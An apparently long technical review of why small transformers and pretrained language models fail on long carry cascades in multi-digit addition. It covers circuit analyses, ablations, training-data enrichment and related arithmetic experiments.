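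### Sorting sums by their carry pattern

Kruthoff separates these two kinds of sum. The dataset for the three-digit models consists of all 500,500 pairs whose total is below 1000, divided into five classes. The shares below come from counting the digit pairs each class allows.

| Class | Share of pairs | Carries | Cascade depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| No column sums to 10 or more | 33.2% | 0 | none |
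| Only the tens sum to 10 or more | 22.3% | 1 | none |
| Units sum to 10 or more, tens to 8 or less | 22.3% | 1 | none |
| Units and tens both sum to 10 or more | 18.2% | 2 | none |
| Units sum to 10 or more, tens to exactly 9 | 4.0% | 2 | 1 |

The last two classes have the same number of carries and the same longest run, but only the last contains a cascade. A test that grouped problems by number of carries would merge the two classes, and the more common one would make up 82% of the merged group.

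The distinction also appears inside the trained models. After the first layer, their internal states formed groups according to whether a column's digits summed to 10 or more, with sums of exactly 9 set apart. When Kruthoff removed the MLP in the second layer, the models mostly lost the ability to add a carry they had detected. In the cascade class, they got none of the tens digits and 12% of the hundreds digits right, and adding 1 to the wrong digits corrected them. In sums without carries, they still got at least 90% of the digits right in each column.

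All six of the main two-layer models reached perfect accuracy. Kruthoff trained on 30% of the pairs, which left about 14,000 depth-1 cascades for testing, so the evidence at that depth is strong. There is no evidence for deeper cascades, because the dataset excludes totals of 1000 or more, which any depth-2 cascade in a three-digit sum would produce.

Classifying every pattern becomes unwieldy as numbers get longer. Kruthoff needs 13 classes for four-digit numbers and 89 for six-digit numbers, and the same method gives 4,181 for 10-digit numbers. Grouping by depth and starting column loses some detail but reduces the number of groups for 10-digit sums to 45.

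### A public contest that allows cascade failures

In 2026, Papailiopoulos set up a public contest to find the smallest transformer that can add two 10-digit numbers. It began when he gave two AI coding agents the same task and they returned models with 6,080 and 1,644 parameters. Other entrants have since trained a model with 62 parameters and built one with 10 by setting its weights by hand. Both have a reported accuracy of 100%.

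To qualify, a model must get at least 99% of 10,000 random sums right. The checking program also runs 10 edge cases, which include the longest possible carries. Paradigm's *About the Addition Competition* describes an investment firm's version of the contest, which counts the edge cases and random sums together. A model needs 9,900 correct answers out of 10,010, so it can qualify despite failing all 10 edge cases and 100 random sums.

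A rule with a lookahead of three columns would pass. It fails on 0.315% of random 10-digit sums, or about 32 in 10,000, and if it also failed every edge case, it would make about 42 errors, below the limit of 110. A rule with a lookahead of two columns would make about 357 errors and fail. The pass mark therefore requires handling cascades only up to depth 2 out of a possible 9.

On Papailiopoulos's leaderboard, a model with 777 parameters scored 99.69%, about what a lookahead of three columns would average, and one with 491 parameters scored 99.97%, the average for four columns. These matches could easily be coincidence, since other faults can produce the same number of errors, and entrants may write the digits in reverse order, which removes the need for a long lookahead. Measuring accuracy at each cascade depth would settle whether the models have these short lookaheads. A test with 1,000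 cascades at each depth from 1 to 9, and a matched control for each cascade, would need 18,000 sums, less than twice as many as the contest uses now.

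## How circuit analysis explained the one-layer model's failures

Accuracy at each cascade depth shows where a model fails but doesn't explain the failures. To explain them, researchers can look for the circuit behind the answers, meaning the components that carry out the computation and the connections between them. Quirke and Barez did this for a small transformer that adds five-digit numbers, in a study that appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2024. Their study appears to be the first to use circuit analysis to explain why a transformer fails on long carries.

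### Three heads, three columns

The model has one layer with three attention heads and an MLP. Quirke and Barez also trained versions with two and four heads, but the division of work was easiest to see with three. With two heads, a single head had to read several pairs of digits at once. With four, two of the heads read the same pairs, so the extra head covered no additional column.

From the equals sign onward, each head attends to the two digits of one column, then moves one column down at the next position. On a chart with one row per position, this forms two parallel staircases, one for each number. The heads are staggered by one column, so together they cover three neighbouring columns at a time.

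When the model works out the thousands digit of the answer, Quirke and Barez give the heads these jobs (the names are added here):

- The sum head reads the thousands column and finds the last digit of its digit sum, which has 10 possible values.
- The near-carry head reads the hundreds column and finds whether its digits sum to 10 or more, to exactly 9, or to less.
- The far-carry head reads the tens column and finds whether its digits sum to 10 or more.

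The MLP combines the three results. It adds 1 to the digit sum if the hundreds column makes a carry, or if the hundreds column sums to 9 and the tens column makes a carry.

Quirke and Barez also give the procedure as pseudocode, which treats every column the same way and stores nothing from one column to the next. The table shows its steps for 45 + 55 and 445 + 555, with a leading zero to make room for the extra answer digit.

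| Sum | Column | Its digit sum | Sum one column down | Sum two columns down | Add a carry? | Digit written |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 045 + 055 | Hundreds | 0 | 9 | 10 | Yes | 1 |
| | Tens | 9 | 10 | none | Yes | 0 |
| | Units | 10 | none | none | No | 0 |
| 0445 + 0555 | Thousands | 0 | 9 | 9 | No | 0 |
| | Hundreds | 9 | 9 | 10 | Yes | 0 |
| | Tens | 9 | 10 | none | Yes | 0 |
| | Units | 10 | none | none | No | 0 |

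The first answer, 100, is correct. The second is 0000 instead of 1000, because the carry into the thousands starts three columns down and the procedure checks only two. It therefore fails on every cascade of depth 2 or more, and a cascade of depth d produces d − 1 wrong digits. For 81818 + 18182, a cascade of depth 4, the procedure gives 099000 instead of 100000.

### What the ablations established

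Quirke and Barez tested which components matter by ablation, which means removing a component's output, or replacing it with an average, and measuring how much the loss rises. On questions without carries, ablating the sum head raised the average loss from 0.05 to 3.7. This is worse than guessing, since giving all ten digits equal probability produces a loss of 2.3. Ablating either of the other heads raised the loss only to 0.08. An appendix numbers the heads differently and gives somewhat different losses, but its results also show that a single head is essential for these questions.

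They also ablated one position at a time. Ablating any of the six positions from the equals sign to the second-last token raised the loss to between 0.32 and 1.18. At all other positions the loss was 0.07, presumably its normal level on those questions. Quirke and Barez conclude that the model could have started calculating while reading the second number, but starts only once the question is complete.

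The heads in a one-layer model read only the tokens themselves, so nothing the model computes before the equals sign can reach the answer. This makes long carries harder, because the model cannot combine column labels while the question is coming in and has to gather everything it needs for an answer digit in a single step.

Quirke and Barez wrote more than 100 test questions by hand and kept them out of the training data. These included simple cases such as 25 + 79, where a carry passes through one column whose digits sum to 9, and cascades such as 123 + 877 and 81818 + 18182. They added 64 random questions, ablated all the heads at one position at a time, and recorded which answer digits were wrong. Ablating each successive position mainly damaged one answer digit, in the order the model writes them. At every position, this error pattern was more than six times as common as the next most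 common one.

The less common patterns are more informative about cascades. Ablating the last of the six positions can affect only the units digit, because the model has already written the others. Yet the sample of results for that position includes 19 answers with another wrong digit: the thousands digit in 11, the ten-thousands in 4 and the hundred-thousands in 4. The intact model must make these errors too.

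A rule that looks ahead two columns should produce errors in exactly these three places. It always gets the hundreds digit right, because that digit depends on only two lower columns, while a rule that looks ahead one column would sometimes get it wrong. None of the 19 answers has a wrong hundreds or tens digit.

However, the pseudocode gets three digits wrong in 81818 + 18182, while each of the 19 answers has only one wrong digit apart from the units. This may be because the test supplied the correct earlier digits, as training does. The leading 1 would then show that the ten-thousands column, which sums to 9, had received a carry, and the model could use this to get the next digit right.

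Quirke and Barez repeated the analysis on a second one-layer model, with a different seed and optimiser and a plus sign at the start of each answer. One head affected every digit, another affected all but the units, and the third affected only the hundreds and above. This matches the proposed division of work, because the units digit needs no carry, the tens digit needs only the carry from the units, and only the hundreds and higher digits have two lower columns to check. Like the first model, the second handled simple sum-9 cases but failed on cascades.

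### What they assumed

The far-carry head has 2 possible results, the near-carry head 3 and the sum head 10, which makes 60 combinations. Quirke and Barez propose that the MLP has memorised the correct answer digit for each combination, but say they have not proved this experimentally. They argue that the MLP is large enough to store 60 entries, which shows only that such a table is possible.

The explanation of the failure does not need the table. If no head reads the column where the carry starts, the MLP cannot take that column into account, whatever method it uses. (Attention is rarely confined to exactly two tokens, so a little information about other columns may still get through.)

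The explanation has a more serious gap at the two highest digits of the answer. The model learned the ten-thousands digit faster than the middle digits and reached a lower loss on it. It also used all its heads at the equals sign, where the standard procedure would not need them all. Quirke and Barez assume that the model has a better algorithm for these two digits, but they did not work out the details. Long cascades can cause errors only in the three highest digits of a five-digit sum's answer, so their account only partly explains two of the three.

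They also assume that the model is too small to learn both ordinary carries and cascades accurately, and therefore learns the more common ordinary carries better. The rarity of cascades cannot fully explain the failures, since their training data already contained extra cascades.

### Checking the account against an error rate

The pseudocode can also be tested by comparing its error rate with a trained model's. By the earlier calculation, a rule that fails at depth 2 or more gets 1.35% of uniformly drawn five-digit sums wrong, or 13,500 in a million. Quirke and colleagues later trained a one-layer, three-head model to reproduce the original result, and it failed on 12,621 questions out of a million, or 1.26%. A rule that failed from depth 1 would get 17.4% wrong, and one that failed only from depth 3 would get 0.09% wrong.

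The measured failure rate is close to the predicted 1.35%, but the difference is too large to be chance, since the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.24% to 1.28%. If the test was uniform, the model must have answered at least about 6% of the deeper cascades correctly. A better algorithm for the two highest digits might explain this, but it cannot have been much better. If the model always got those two digits right, only cascades that start in the units would cause errors, and the failure rate would be 0.45%.

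Quirke and colleagues describe the test only as 1 million questions, without saying how they drew them. In 60% of their training data, they had changed random digits to make more columns sum to 9. If the test questions came from the same generator, the result would mean something quite different.

Suppose, for illustration, that the generator picks each column for this change with probability one half. A rule that fails from depth 2 would then get about 13% of the test wrong, while one that fails only at depth 4 would get about 1.24% wrong, almost exactly what the researchers measured. So we can't conclude from the error rate alone that the model fails from depth 2.

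Quirke and Barez did, however, find separate evidence for this. Loss was low on sums like 45 + 55 and high on sums like 445 + 555. If the later model behaves the same way, a failure rate of 1.26% suggests that the test sums were drawn uniformly, or nearly so. The match is then a useful consistency check, but not independent confirmation.

The number is stronger evidence against the rule that the model fails from depth 1 onward, because extra cascades would only push that rule's failure rate above 17.4%. This matters because the later paper describes the original model as if it had exactly this fault. According to Quirke and colleagues, the model used only digit sums and simple carries. Their example of its failure is 555 + 446, which it answered as 0901 instead of 1001.

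A rule with a two-column lookahead would answer 0001. An answer of 0901 requires missing the carry into the hundreds, which has passed through only one sum-9 column. A model that failed at this depth, depth 1, would also get 45 + 55 wrong. The illustration conflicts with both the original analysis and the later paper's own measurement, so it probably shows a simplified version of the algorithm rather than the model's usual behaviour.

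### Whether the analysis found the gap

Quirke and Barez write in their introduction that analysis predicted a rare case with high loss and that experiments then confirmed it. *Towards Interpretability of 5 digit addition* (Quirke, 2023), written earlier for an Apart Research hackathon, gives some idea of what they expected. Before running any experiments, Quirke split addition into small tasks, including detecting a column that sums to 9 and passing a carry through it.

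Quirke expected a model to reach 50% accuracy on a typical digit by adding the digits in its column, 95% by also using ordinary carries, and 100% by also handling columns that sum to 9. The hypothesis therefore did not predict a failure on cascades.

Quirke suggested testing 00550 + 00450 and 22662 + 22342 to find the components that pass a carry through a sum-9 column. In both sums the carry passes through only one such column, so a model with a two-column lookahead gets them right. None of the other suggested sums contains a longer cascade, so the proposed experiments would not have shown whether the model could handle one.

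The failure appears in the later study's section on training, before the analysis of the heads. Quirke and Barez plotted the training loss for each task separately, and the curve for sum-9 cases was much noisier than the others. They traced the noise to cascades of depth 2 or more. This is plausible because a training batch holds only 64 questions. Under uniform sampling, a batch would contain 0.86 such cascades on average, so the loss would jump whenever a batch included one or two. Adding cascades to the data would change the average, but the number would still vary from batch to batch.

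A researcher who knew how carries work could have found this failure without looking inside the model, by sorting the sums by depth and comparing the losses. Price and colleagues had already found a similar weakness in the Neural GPU by testing it on long carries. The published evidence fits better with the failure being visible in the loss curves before the circuit analysis explained it. However, papers don't always present work in the order it was done, so the analysis of the heads may have come first.

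The explanation was still useful for predicting which other sums would fail. In their limitations section, Quirke and Barez describe the problem as difficulty adding two nine-digit numbers that sum to 1 billion, such as 999,999,999 + 1. Only about one in a billion random pairs has that total, but their pseudocode would fail on about 3.1% of random nine-digit sums, most of which look nothing like this example. It would also correctly add 500,000,000 and 500,000,000, which total 1 billion.

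### Why the final losses do not show the problem

A table in the same study seems to contradict this account. Of the three question types it lists, the sum-9 type has the lowest final training loss.

| Type of question | Share of the training data | Final loss |
|---|---|---|
| Digit sums only | 61% | 0.021 |
| Ordinary carry | 33% | 0.001 |
| Carry through a sum-9 column | 6% | below 0.001 |

These losses are hard to interpret mainly because the last row pools simple cases with cascades. Its example, 17811 + 22222 = 040033, has depth 1. Quirke and Barez warn that the losses are not very informative because the three types differ so much in frequency in the enriched data, but frequency alone does not make the average for a type misleading.

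Under uniform sampling, in about 92% of five-digit sums where a carry passes through a sum-9 column, it passes through no more than one such column in a row. A model could therefore fail on every deeper cascade and still get about 92% of these sums right. A reader who saw only the pooled accuracy might mistake the errors for random noise.

Pooling cannot fully explain a loss below 0.001, though. When a model writes a wrong digit, it has given the correct one a probability of at most one half, so the loss on that digit is at least 0.69. Averaged over the six answer digits, the loss for the question is at least 0.115. If the model fails on the 8% of these questions that contain deeper cascades, the average loss for the type is at least 0.009, nine times the limit in the table.

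The sample behind the figure may therefore have contained few or no deep cascades. If it was a single batch of 64 uniformly sampled questions, there was a 42% chance that it contained none. The chance would be smaller if the data included extra cascades.

The losses for individual answer digits are also a poor guide to the model's weak spot. The tens digit has a final loss of 0.046, about three quarters of the total for all six digits, while the two highest digits are both below 0.001. Yet no cascade can affect the tens digit, because its carry can come only from the units. Anyone relying on these two tables would look first at the tens digit in sums without carries, where a two-column lookahead never makes a mistake.

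## What happens when training data contain more cascades

A small transformer can fail on long carries for at least three reasons. Its training data may contain too few of them. The network may be too small to compute where a distant carry starts, however many examples it gets. Or the answer format may require the model to output the highest digit before it has followed the carry up from the units.

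Each reason suggests a different remedy: adding more cascades to the training data, using a larger network, or writing the answer with the units digit first. But the reasons overlap. A model that writes the units digit first needs less computation for each digit, and a model too small for the general rule may still do well if its training data contain enough special cases to memorise. An experiment can separate the reasons only if it changes one and keeps the others fixed.

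### Altering digits to create cascades

Quirke and colleagues altered 60% of their training data and left the rest random. For addition, they picked one of the two numbers and changed a random subset of its digits so that each column with a changed digit summed to 9.

The sum 38152 + 46729 = 84881 contains no cascade. Changing the tens, hundreds and thousands digits of the second number gives 38152 + 41849 = 80001. The units still sum to 11, but their carry now passes through three sum-9 columns. If the procedure also changes the units digit, the sum becomes 38152 + 41847 = 79999, with four sum-9 columns and no carry. The altered data therefore include long runs of sum-9 columns without a carry, so a model cannot simply learn to assume a carry whenever such a run appears.

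The effect on cascade frequency depends on how many digits the procedure changes, which the description leaves open. Suppose that it alters each column with probability one half. This is an assumption, as is the further one that addition-only training spends the whole 60% on this kind of alteration (the other two kinds that Quirke and colleagues list concern subtraction). A column then sums to 9 with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55 and makes a carry with probability 0.5 × 0.45 = 0.225. For five-digit sums, the probability of a depth-4 cascade is

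0.225 × 0.55⁴ = 0.0206

or about 2% of altered sums, compared with 0.0045% of uniform ones.

The two-layer, five-digit model that trained fastest took 15,000 steps of 64 sums each, or 960,000 sums. The table shows how many cascades those sums would contain under these assumptions.

| Depth of cascade | Share of uniform sums | Share of altered sums | Number in 960,000 uniform sums | Number if 60% are altered |
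|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 17.4% | 44.9% | 167,000 | 325,000 |
| 2 or more | 1.35% | 20.4% | 13,000 | 123,000 |
| 3 or more | 0.090% | 7.5% | 860 | 43,000 |
| 4 | 0.0045% | 2.1% | 43 | 12,000 |

Training would include a depth-4 cascade about once every 350 steps without alteration, compared with an average of about four every five steps with it. The exact figure depends on the assumed share of columns altered. Altering a quarter of them would give about 2,200 depth-4 cascades, and three quarters about 23,000. Altering nearly all of them would reduce the number again, because a cascade also needs a column that produces the carry.

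Alteration matters much more for longer numbers. Quirke and colleagues trained their 10-digit model on 2.56 million sums. If all of these had been drawn uniformly, the chance that at least one contained a depth-9 cascade would have been about 1 in 870. With alteration at the assumed rate, about 1,600 of them would contain one. So uniform training data would include a few examples of the hardest type of sum for a five-digit model, but a 10-digit model would have to extend a rule learned from shorter cascades.

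### More cascades did not repair the one-layer model

Quirke and colleagues describe finding the sums that early models got wrong and enriching the training data to remove those errors. This suggests that the early models had seen too few examples of such sums. However, they report in their appendix on training that raising the frequency of cascades made training faster but did not reduce the loss, which complicates that explanation. Quirke and Barez had also added cascades to the training data of the original one-layer model, and it still had a high loss on sums like 445 + 555.

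Adding a second layer to the network did help. Quirke and colleagues reproduced the original failure with a one-layer, three-head model, which still got 1.26% of questions wrong after 30,000 training steps. A two-layer, three-head model with the same random seed made no errors in a million questions after 15,000 steps. It had trained on half as many sums and still wrote the highest digit first.

Both models probably used the same data generator. If so, a shortage of cascades cannot be the only reason the one-layer model failed. The comparison also shows that the usual output order does not by itself prevent accurate addition. It does not show which part of the larger network was necessary, because a second layer adds parameters and an MLP as well as another round of attention.

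Quirke and colleagues list several other changes that did not reduce the loss. Using four or five heads in a one-layer model did not help, even though five heads could in principle read all five columns. The one-layer model may therefore be limited by the solution it learns in training, and not only by how many columns its heads could read.

They also replaced the equals sign with the word "equals", which gave the model several extra positions between the end of the question and the first answer digit. The extra positions could not help, because the heads in a one-layer model read only the tokens themselves.

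A model with two layers and two heads per layer did not reduce the loss either, so adding a layer was not always enough. The number of heads may be the reason. In the worked examples of accurate models, two first-layer heads together add the digits in a column, while another head gathers carry information. A model with only two heads per layer would have to divide this work differently. This explanation is a guess based on the larger models, and Quirke and colleagues do not test it.

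### What a second layer makes possible

With two layers, a model can first work out what each column does and then use those results to find the carry.

When the model reads a digit of the second number, the matching digit of the first number is already available. The first layer can combine the two digits and store the column's label at that position (as before, 1 for a certain carry, 0 for none and U for uncertain).

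In the second layer, an attention head at the answer position can attend to the labels of all the lower columns. If it scores columns labelled U very low and the nearest of the other columns highest, almost all its attention falls on the deciding column, and it copies that column's label.

For the thousands digit of 445 + 555, this head would skip the hundreds and tens columns, read a 1 from the units column, and output a carry. For 444 + 555, it would skip the same columns and read a 0. A longer cascade would not need a third layer, because attention can reach a distant column as directly as a near one.

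This construction shows only that two layers can be enough. A trained model may use a different arrangement, and Quirke and colleagues do not claim to have shown that any single head selects the deciding column.

### The comparison that is still missing

The two-layer models with perfect test scores have one more layer than a basic one-layer model trained on uniform sums, and their training data contain many more cascades. The one-layer result shows that adding cascades alone was not enough. Researchers would need to train a two-layer, three-head model on uniform sums and test it at each cascade depth to find out whether the second layer alone would have been enough.

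Quirke and colleagues do not report such a run, although the models they released include training variants that they do not analyse. The result for five digits is hard to predict. Forty-three depth-4 cascades may be enough if the model has already learned the general rule from the 13,000 sums with depth 2 or more, but they are probably too few if it learns each depth separately.

The nearest available comparison comes from Kruthoff, who did not increase the proportion of cascades in the training data. Kruthoff trained one-layer and two-layer models on the same share of the three-digit pairs, which included about 6,000 cascades of depth 1. Only the two-layer models reached perfect accuracy.

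The internal states differed too. After the attention step in their second layer, the two-layer models grouped the sums by whether a column needed a carry. The one-layer models did not do this at any stage. These networks produce all the answer digits at once, so output order does not explain the difference between them.

Kruthoff's result isolates the effect of the number of layers better than the results for five-digit sums do, but only for cascades up to depth 1. It shows that a two-layer model can learn to pass a carry through one sum-9 column without extra examples, but not whether it would learn longer cascades. Kruthoff's models also needed only two heads per layer, but their task was easier because the numbers were shorter and every position could attend to the whole question.

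Kruthoff also tried adding just 100 six-digit sums to the three-digit training data, and the resulting models were close to perfect on six digits. A random set of that size would contain only one or two cascades of depth 2 or more. But a rule that fails on all such cascades would still get more than 98% of random six-digit sums right, so the high accuracy doesn't establish that so few examples are enough. Accuracy by depth would show whether the extra sums taught the model to handle longer cascades or only to add longer numbers.

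### Balancing the number of carries

Lee and colleagues instead balanced their training data by number of carries. They chose 10,000 three-digit addition examples, with about 2,500 for each number of carries from zero to three. Under uniform sampling, the shares would be 16.6%, 35.9%, 33.9% and 13.6%. They compared this set with random sampling and with a set that contained more short numbers, and found that balanced data improved accuracy in all cases.

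This experiment isolates the effect of the mix of examples, since the model and the size of the training set stayed the same. It is weaker evidence about cascades, because balancing the number of carries adds few of them. If the examples within each group are otherwise random, the share of sums with a cascade of depth 1 or more rises only from 9.0% to 11.6%, and the share with depth 2 rises from 0.45% to 0.83%, or from 45 to 83 in 10,000 examples. Altering digits at the assumed rate would produce depth-2 cascades in 6.8% of the altered sums.

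The improvement may therefore come from more training on ordinary carries. Random sampling also gave poor results on two-digit addition, which Lee and colleagues attribute to a lack of short examples.

The earlier comparison of output orders used this balanced data, so it largely isolates the effect of order. With 10,000 training examples, the network scored 87.18% on random test sums with ordinary output and 99.97% with reversed output. It had six layers, and later models learned to add accurately in the usual order with only two, so the lower score is not obviously due to too few layers.

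Writing answers in the usual digit order made the whole task harder to learn from 10,000 examples, so long cascades are not the main explanation either. The model trained this way got about 12.8% of the sums wrong, but only 9% of random three-digit sums contain any cascade. Even if it failed on all of those, nearly a third of its errors must have been on other sums.

Part of the difficulty may arise because standard training supplies the correct earlier digits. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) compares standard and reversed three-digit addition with a "teacherless" format, in which a placeholder symbol replaces every answer digit in the input. The model must still predict the same digits in the same order, but without seeing the earlier ones. The paper interprets the accuracy curves as a hint that standard training encourages a form of cheating, possibly by letting the model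 infer later digits from the leading ones.

Such a shortcut would be especially useful in a cascade, where a leading 1 shows that the sum-9 column to its right received a carry. In 445 + 555, the leading 1 therefore gives the hundreds digit, and the same reasoning then gives the tens digit. During training, the model has to work out where the carry came from only for the leading digit, and the other digits can follow from it. Adding more cascades makes the model perform this difficult first step more often, but the shortcut remains available for the rest of the answer.

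### Balanced data and separators in multiplication

Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026), in *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, trained six-layer transformers to multiply four-digit numbers and write the answer from the highest digit down. Random products with many carries are rare, so they skewed their million training examples to include plenty with each possible number of carries, from 0 to 7. They count a carry whenever an output column receives an amount above zero, which in multiplication can be as large as 30.

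They then compared two ways of writing the same problems. With a space between the digits, the best model got 89% of test problems exactly right, and models with two other seeds got 80% and 78%. Without spaces, a model got only 1% right, and the middle digits of its answers never became accurate, even though its training curve runs for twice as many steps. This was a single run, but the gap is much larger than the differences between seeds with spaces.

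Both formats used carry-balanced data, so balancing the carries was clearly not enough to make the task learnable. The experiment does not show how much it helped, because there was no comparison with uniform data. The order of the answer digits also stayed the same, so the experiment isolates the effect of the spaces.

The reason for that effect is less clear. Each space gives the model a position where it can prepare the next digit without also representing the previous one. But the spaces also add positions for computation and may make columns easier to match up. Satariyan and colleagues suggest testing these explanations separately, for instance by putting spaces only in the question or only in the answer.

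Extra positions can help here because the network has several layers, so later positions can use results computed at earlier ones. This was impossible in the one-layer adder that Quirke and colleagues gave the word "equals". The multiplication study doesn't show whether spaces would help a small addition model with long cascades, because it measures the number of carries, not how far each one travels.

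### When the number base limits how far carries travel

Another way to test the role of data is to keep the model the same and change how far carries can travel. *The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization* (Gomezjurado Gonzalez, 2026) did this with one step of the Collatz map, which halves an even number and turns an odd number n into 3n + 1. A transformer with six encoder and six decoder layers took a number in one of six bases and output the result in the same base, most significant digit first.

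To calculate 3n + 1 by hand in base b, we start with a carry of 1 at the units digit. For each digit d, we compute 3d + c, where c is the incoming carry, then write the remainder after dividing by b and carry the quotient. The carry can be 0, 1 or 2.

In base 6, the outgoing carry depends only on the digit. Digits 0 and 1 produce a carry of 0, digits 2 and 3 produce 1, and digits 4 and 5 produce 2. In base 8, the outgoing carry from digits 2 and 5 also depends on the incoming carry. A 2 produces 0 if the incoming carry is 0 or 1, and 1 if it is 2. A 5 produces 1 if the incoming carry is 0, and 2 otherwise. Gomezjurado Gonzalez calls such digits carry-sensitive. They play the same role as sum-9 columns in addition.

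The numbers 170 and 173 show the effect. (The real task would halve 170, so the first row is only an illustration of the multiplication.)

| n | n in base 6 | 3n + 1 in base 6 | n in base 8 | 3n + 1 in base 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 170 | 442 | 2211 | 252 | 777 |
| 173 | 445 | 2224 | 255 | 1010 |

In both bases, only the last digit of n changes. In base 6, this affects the last two digits of the result, but in base 8 it changes every digit and adds another.

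Gomezjurado Gonzalez summarises the difference with a carry measure, η₁. Each possible incoming carry gives a distribution of outgoing carries when the digit is random. η₁ is the largest total-variation distance between any two of these distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same set of outcomes. If the outgoing carry never depends on the incoming one, η₁ is 0. For the map 3n + 1, this happens when 3 divides the base b, and η₁ is 1/b in the other bases tested.

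In decimal addition, a random column sends a carry with probability 0.45 if none arrives and 0.55 if one does. The difference, 0.10, is the probability that the column's digits sum to 9.

The next table gives the number of different training integers needed for 90% accuracy on new integers, averaged over two random seeds for each base and rounded. All the integers came from the range 1 to 200,000.

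| Base | Training integers needed | Carry measure | Length of the longest inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 410 | 0 | 7 digits |
| 12 | 1,700 | 0 | 5 digits |
| 24 | 2,000 | 0 | 4 digits |
| 16 | 5,500 | 1/16 | 5 digits |
| 8 | 6,200 | 1/8 | 6 digits |
| 2 | 7,300 | 1/2 | 18 digits |

Models needed about 15 times as many training integers in base 8 as in base 6, while the two seeds for any one base differed by less than 14%. With enough data, the models reached full or almost full accuracy in every base, so the base mainly affected how many examples they needed.

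Before training, Gomezjurado Gonzalez wrote down three comparisons to check that shorter inputs did not explain the result. If only input length mattered, base 6 would need more examples than base 8 or base 16, and bases 12 and 16 would need the same number. Under the carry measure, base 6 should need fewer than either, and base 12 fewer than base 16. The results matched the carry measure in all three comparisons. The number of examples needed differed by factors of about 15, 13 and 3, much more than it differed between seeds.

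Further planned experiments make it unlikely that bases that are multiples of 3 are easier for some reason other than how far carries can travel. With 5n + 1, carries cannot travel far in bases 10 and 20, and these became the easiest bases. Base 10 needed about 470 training integers, while base 6, previously the easiest, needed about 10,000. The original pattern also held for a decoder-only transformer, and for models with about a quarter of the parameters and about four times as many. In base 8, the largest model needed only about 40% fewer training integers than the smallest.

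Gomezjurado Gonzalez also tested integer division by 3, where the remainder carries from the highest digit to the lowest, the order in which the model writes them. Bases 6 and 12 still needed far fewer examples than the other bases. Long-distance dependence can therefore make a task harder to learn even when the model writes the digits in the order of that dependence.

The evidence about individual errors is weaker because Gomezjurado Gonzalez did not plan that analysis before training. Models trained on slightly too few integers to reach 90% accuracy did worse on odd inputs in bases 8 and 16 as the longest run of carry-sensitive digits grew. Doubling the number of training integers did not remove this decline. The pattern looks very much like the cascade failures in addition, but it needs a planned test.

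The carry measure does not explain all the differences either. It is zero for bases 6, 12 and 24, but models needed far fewer training examples in base 6 than in the other two. Gomezjurado Gonzalez noticed afterwards that the number of examples needed rose with the number of digit symbols, which determines how many different patterns a small training set has to cover.

The experiment isolates the effect of the number base on the amount of data needed, and the planned checks make carry structure a good explanation for much of that effect. It did not add more long carries to the training data. It also measured average accuracy, so a model that reaches 90% may still fail on the longest carries. However, these are much more common here than in decimal addition. In base 8, a quarter of all digits are carry-sensitive, and about one in 1,000 random five-digit strings consists entirely of such digits.

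### A network that takes longer over longer carries

*NCPU* (Zhechev and Walas, 2026) describes a model whose amount of computation can match the length of the carry. The model is a neural cellular automaton, a grid of cells that repeatedly updates itself with one learned rule. Each cell's update depends only on a 7 × 7 neighbourhood. For addition, the binary digits appear as small discs on the grid, and the result has to reach another set of discs through the cells in between.

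The researchers measured how many updates each output bit needed before it stayed correct. Without a carry, this took 6 to 9 updates, and at the end of an eight-bit carry chain it took 33 to 35. Each extra bit in the chain added about 3.5 updates on average, ranging from 2.6 to 4.4 across three models. The loss function scored only the output bits, at every step of the run, and did not require the models to carry in this way.

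Ablation supports the idea that a travelling carry signal causes the delay. Each cell stores 16 numbers, called channels. When Zhechev and Walas set one particular channel to zero in an eight-bit model, 90% of sums without carries stayed correct, but only 18% of those with a chain of three or more bits did. Two other models gave similar results. The eight-bit tests included only ten carry-free sums, so the 90% is a rough figure.

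These measurements isolate the link between carry length and computation time within a trained model. They do not compare different amounts of training data, and the model is an automaton, not a transformer. Given enough updates, the automaton can move the carry one place at a time, whereas a transformer has to reach the deciding column by a shortcut such as attention.

The automata also learned to add numbers longer than those in training. Models trained on numbers of three or more bits got at least 98% of the output bits right on numbers of up to eight bits, while those trained on two-bit numbers did worse as the numbers grew. Zhechev and Walas suggest that three bits are the minimum because only then does a carry pass through a position between the lowest and highest bits. If they are right, the training data must include that step but not every length of carry. They have not tested this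 directly. Accuracy per bit is also higher than the share of answers that are entirely correct. At 98% per bit, that share would be about 83% if errors in the nine output bits were independent.

Models trained on eight-bit sums came much closer to exact addition. Two of them failed on only 7 and 6 of the 65,536 possible pairs when stopped after 128 updates, the most used in training. But when Zhechev and Walas ran four adders for longer, three of them got most answers wrong by update 256.

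## Carry errors in pretrained language models

The models described so far learned almost entirely from arithmetic. A pretrained language model learns to add mainly from the sums in ordinary text, and people outside the company that trained it cannot easily find out how many long carries that text contained. Researchers therefore mostly have to test such models with specially chosen sums or measure what happens inside them.

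Baeumel and colleagues tested three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters: Mistral-7B, Gemma-7B and Llama-3-8B. They argue that these models predict a carry from only the next column, whereas the one-layer adder that Quirke and Barez analysed used the next two. If the digits in the next column sum to 9, the proposed rule picks carry or no carry at random. In a later version of the paper, Baeumel and colleagues replaced Gemma-7B with Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B.

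### Five sets of three-digit sums

The Mistral and Gemma models write one digit per token, so they must output the hundreds digit first. Baeumel and colleagues wrote five sets of 100 sums. The sets differ in whether a carry reaches the hundreds digit and where that carry starts. The table shows how often each model got the hundreds digit right. The Gemma-2 figures come from the later version.

| Type of sum | Example | Proposed rule | Mistral-7B | Gemma-7B | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
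|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No carry | 231 + 124 = 355 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98% | 100% |
| Carry from the units stops at the tens | 236 + 125 = 361 | 100% | 100% | 99% | 96% | 99% |
| Tens make a carry | 252 + 163 = 415 | 100% | 100% | 99% | 99% | 100% |
| Cascade through the tens | 246 + 155 = 401 | 50% | 77% | 81% | 68% | 94% |
| Tens sum to 9, no carry | 256 + 142 = 398 | 50% | 71% | 86% | 75% | 80% |

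The errors are concentrated in sums whose tens digits add up to 9, as the rule predicts. But all four models do much better on these sums than the rule would.

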